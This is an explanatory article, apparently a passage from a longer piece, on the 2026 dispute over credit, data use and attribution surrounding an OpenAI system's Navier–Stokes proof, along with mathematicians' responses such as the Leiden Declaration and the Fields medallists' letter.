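Buckmaster says that OpenAI made two proposals on 6 September. In one, he and Alpöge would publish their Euler result and OpenAI would follow with Navier–Stokes the next day. In the other, Buckmaster alone would write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge that an OpenAI model had solved the problem. He says that Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author because Alpöge works at Anthropic. Buckmaster declined both proposals. When he said he might go public, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career.

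Bubeck called the allegations false. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* summarises the account he then gave on 8 September. He said he had suggested that Buckmaster could be lead author on a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, but had thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He said he "never ever" asked to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. He also said the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. He apologised deeply for the remark about Buckmaster's career. Altman wrote that his team had acted with integrity.

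Both accounts describe a Navier–Stokes paper with Buckmaster but not Alpöge as an author. They differ over whether Bubeck also wanted Alpöge off the Euler papers, and Buckmaster's wording is ambiguous on this point. Alpöge, who was on neither call, wrote that he didn't care about authorship "on that step", which suggests that he too thought the demand was about Navier–Stokes. He also wrote that OpenAI had offered a Millennium Prize if he took his name off the paper. Altman confirms only that the company offered to suggest that the pair receive the prize. Nobody independent has examined the calls or the messages.

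Even by his own account, Bubeck offered credit as if it were something a company could hand out. In his first message, he promised that "all the academic accolades" would go to Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI says it believed at the time that the two had also solved Navier–Stokes. If it did believe this, the offer recognised their priority. But by the time Bubeck discussed a rewrite, he knew that they had solved Euler, and Buckmaster had not seen OpenAI's proof. Buckmaster could have earned authorship by working through the proof and explaining it, provided that the paper stated that this was his contribution. Neither account mentions an offer to Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa, whose strategy both teams had drawn on.

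### Whether private drafts reached the model

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. On the calls, Buckmaster asked whether the model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. He says that he was told it did not look up user data, and that he got no answer about training. His statement said that he had not seen OpenAI's proof and did not know whether the company had used their data. He wrote, "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

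A customer's draft could reach an AI system if agents search stored conversations while working on a problem, or if the company trains a model on conversations. OpenAI denies the first. It wrote in its post that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed "specific user data". According to TNW, chief research officer Mark Chen told reporters that no person or AI system had searched user data to solve the problem. Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran without live access to the web.

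OpenAI wrote that it could not "rule out" that de-identified data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it called this unlikely. De-identifying a conversation removes names and other personal details but leaves the mathematics, which is what the pair cared about.

Alpöge gave OpenAI credit for "straight coming clean" in that sentence, although the company admitted only that it doesn't know. Buckmaster, by contrast, quoted another line from the post, about training the new model since 28 August, and called it an open admission that OpenAI had used data from after he and Alpöge found their result. He asked whether it was ethical to use customers' data to scoop them. But the line gives only the date when training began, and the training text could be older, so it is consistent with his suspicion but doesn't confirm it.

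On X, one of the most popular summaries of the dispute ended with Buckmaster's question about training and the words "no answer". As eChai Ventures notes, every line of the summary was in his statement, but the summary left out his disclaimer. Bryan said it was unfair to suggest that OpenAI had trained on the pair's work.

The answer depends partly on account settings. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on what business customers type, while people with personal accounts have to opt out, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. TNW says the most helpful facts would be which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain. Opting out late may not be enough. Thom switched off training on 29 June, but the setting doesn't show what happened to his earlier conversations.

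Companies could avoid some of this by answering the two questions separately. The claims "our agents did not search your conversations" and "your conversations were not in the training data" need different evidence.

### Naming who did what

The press disagreed on who had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Quanta Magazine credited AI in its headline and "mathematicians at OpenAI" in the line below, while Scientific American credited a start-up. According to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), the paper lists OpenAI as its author and acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together.

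The society also points out that the paper cites earlier work by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose strategy is closely related to the one in the proof. Neither OpenAI's announcement on X nor the main text of its web post mentioned them, though the main text did congratulate Buckmaster and Alpöge. The announcement had a far larger audience than the paper, and it didn't tell those readers where the strategy came from. Similarly, the press release for the invented X-ray study left out the portable scanners mentioned in the appendix.

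| Contributor | Contribution | Accurate verb |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng | A way to build a blowup with an outside force | Devised |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge | A smooth force for the Euler equations, published first | Extended |
| OpenAI's system | The Navier–Stokes proof | Produced |
| OpenAI's staff | Choosing the problem, dividing the work, passing results between groups | Directed |
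| Jean Leray, Thomas Hou, Guo Luo and others | Work on the equations since 1934, including a 2013 blowup of the Euler equations inside a cylinder | Prepared the ground |

Whether the system should count as an author depends partly on what authorship is for. An author answers questions about the work, corrects mistakes and receives recognition, which Merton saw as a scientist's main reward. A language model has no career to advance, and it can't answer questions after the company retires it. But naming only the staff would imply that they found the mathematics, which Bubeck says they couldn't have done. The best solution is to say that the system produced the proof and to name the people who take responsibility for it.

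Naming the system also advertises it. OpenAI says that it released the result to report on the progress of its models, and that it doesn't intend to claim the prize. A fair account should therefore include the size of the effort, so that readers don't imagine a customer typing one question into a chatbot. A credit paragraph for a long article might read:

In September 2026 an OpenAI system proved that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on it. A computer has checked the proof in Lean. Its strategy is closely related to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had developed. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, using Claude and Codex, had already extended that strategy to smooth forces for the simpler Euler equations. OpenAI's staff began work after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about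 the pair's result, and directed about 10,000 agents. They say they had not seen the pair's work, but can't rule out that data from the pair's use of OpenAI's products helped to train their models.

A news story has less room, but it can still credit the people whom Fefferman called the heroes by saying that an OpenAI system solved the problem "with a strategy that two Spanish-based mathematicians developed".

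Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and two colleagues announced a different Euler result, without an outside force, within three hours of Buckmaster and Alpöge's announcement. It received almost no notice, although Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who follows the subject closely, read it that morning. He wrote that it still lacked a rigorous proof of one important step.

### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had been preparing rules for such cases before September. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, dated 2 June 2026, grew out of a workshop in the Netherlands in September 2025 and is endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. Scientific American reports that many attendees had worried about the growing number of AI proofs, and adds that language models often repeat people's ideas without attribution. The declaration advises mathematicians, their organisations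 and governments. According to the University of Edinburgh's summary, it also asks companies to meet the same standards as academic researchers.

The declaration's advice to policymakers includes "Don't believe the hype", TNW reports, because technology companies have a commercial reason to overstate what their products can do. Michael Harris, a Columbia mathematician who co-wrote the declaration, argued in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that companies' publicity, repeated uncritically in the press, gives a distorted picture of mathematics, whose main purpose in his view is to expand human understanding.

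The group published the text only after everyone involved had agreed to it. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist at Leiden University who took part, told Gizmodo that the process "tested everyone's patience". A text that needs everyone's agreement has to be broad, and profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, describes this one as essentially an affirmation of the discipline's long-established norms. Christoph Sorger, the union's secretary general, did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence.

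Existing norms cover part of the Navier–Stokes case. Mathematicians cite the people whose strategy they use, as OpenAI's paper did. Academic standards have much less influence on a company's announcement, because no editor or referee reads it first. For private drafts, the closest precedent is the rule that a referee who sees an unpublished manuscript may not use its ideas. A company that sells research tools sees far more unpublished work than any referee. To follow that rule, it would need to keep the work out of training, or at least keep records good enough to tell whether it was included.

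### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, reported it as a sign of growing alarm. More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). The letter raises questions about attribution, plagiarism and rushed announcements, but it mainly argues that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

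Timothy Gowers, the Fields medallist who had helped to check OpenAI's unit distance proof, agreed with much of the letter but didn't sign it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, objected that some mathematicians have always solved problems in order to understand, while others have wanted to understand so that they can solve problems. He belongs to the second group and didn't want to tell its members that they had the wrong temperament. He also disclosed that OpenAI gives him free and early access to some models but has never paid him.

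Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU in Munich, thought the letter was too easy on mathematicians. He wrote in Proofs and Prompts that universities hire people by counting their papers, and that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. He thought twenty-five of the most honoured people in the field had wasted a chance to propose changes to that system.

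Writing in the same collection, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, which competes with OpenAI in this work, disagreed with the letter. He argued that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that machine-checked proofs extend their tools. He accepted that AI upsets a system that gives prizes to the first person to solve a hard problem, but compared this with finding longitude, once a celebrated skill that satellites made unnecessary. The comparison suits a problem where people want the solution itself, but it suits Navier–Stokes less well because the blowup has no immediate practical use and mathematicians valued the problem partly for the ideas that came from attempts on it.

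Tao had described that risk on 3 September, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about its proof. He imagined a company solving Navier–Stokes with enormous computing power and keeping the process private, so the field would gain almost nothing even though the problem was settled. He compared problems posed before the AI era to "a non-renewable resource" and suggested that mathematicians might have to declare some of them off-limits to automated solvers. Such a ban would be hard to enforce against a company with its own computers.

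Tao gave an example of how credit can be misplaced. Number theorists had shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 246 apart. At the end of August the mathematician Stadlmann posted a preprint with a new theorem that lowered the figure to 240. Within days, by Tao's account, several AI companies were racing to announce lower figures on social media. Each lower figure is correct and new, and a headline can report it in a few words, but Stadlmann's theorem was the larger contribution.

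Tao then proposed that companies instead compete to be "the first to announce a new mathematical insight". The winner would be harder to identify, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, but specialists have to judge whether it contains a new idea.
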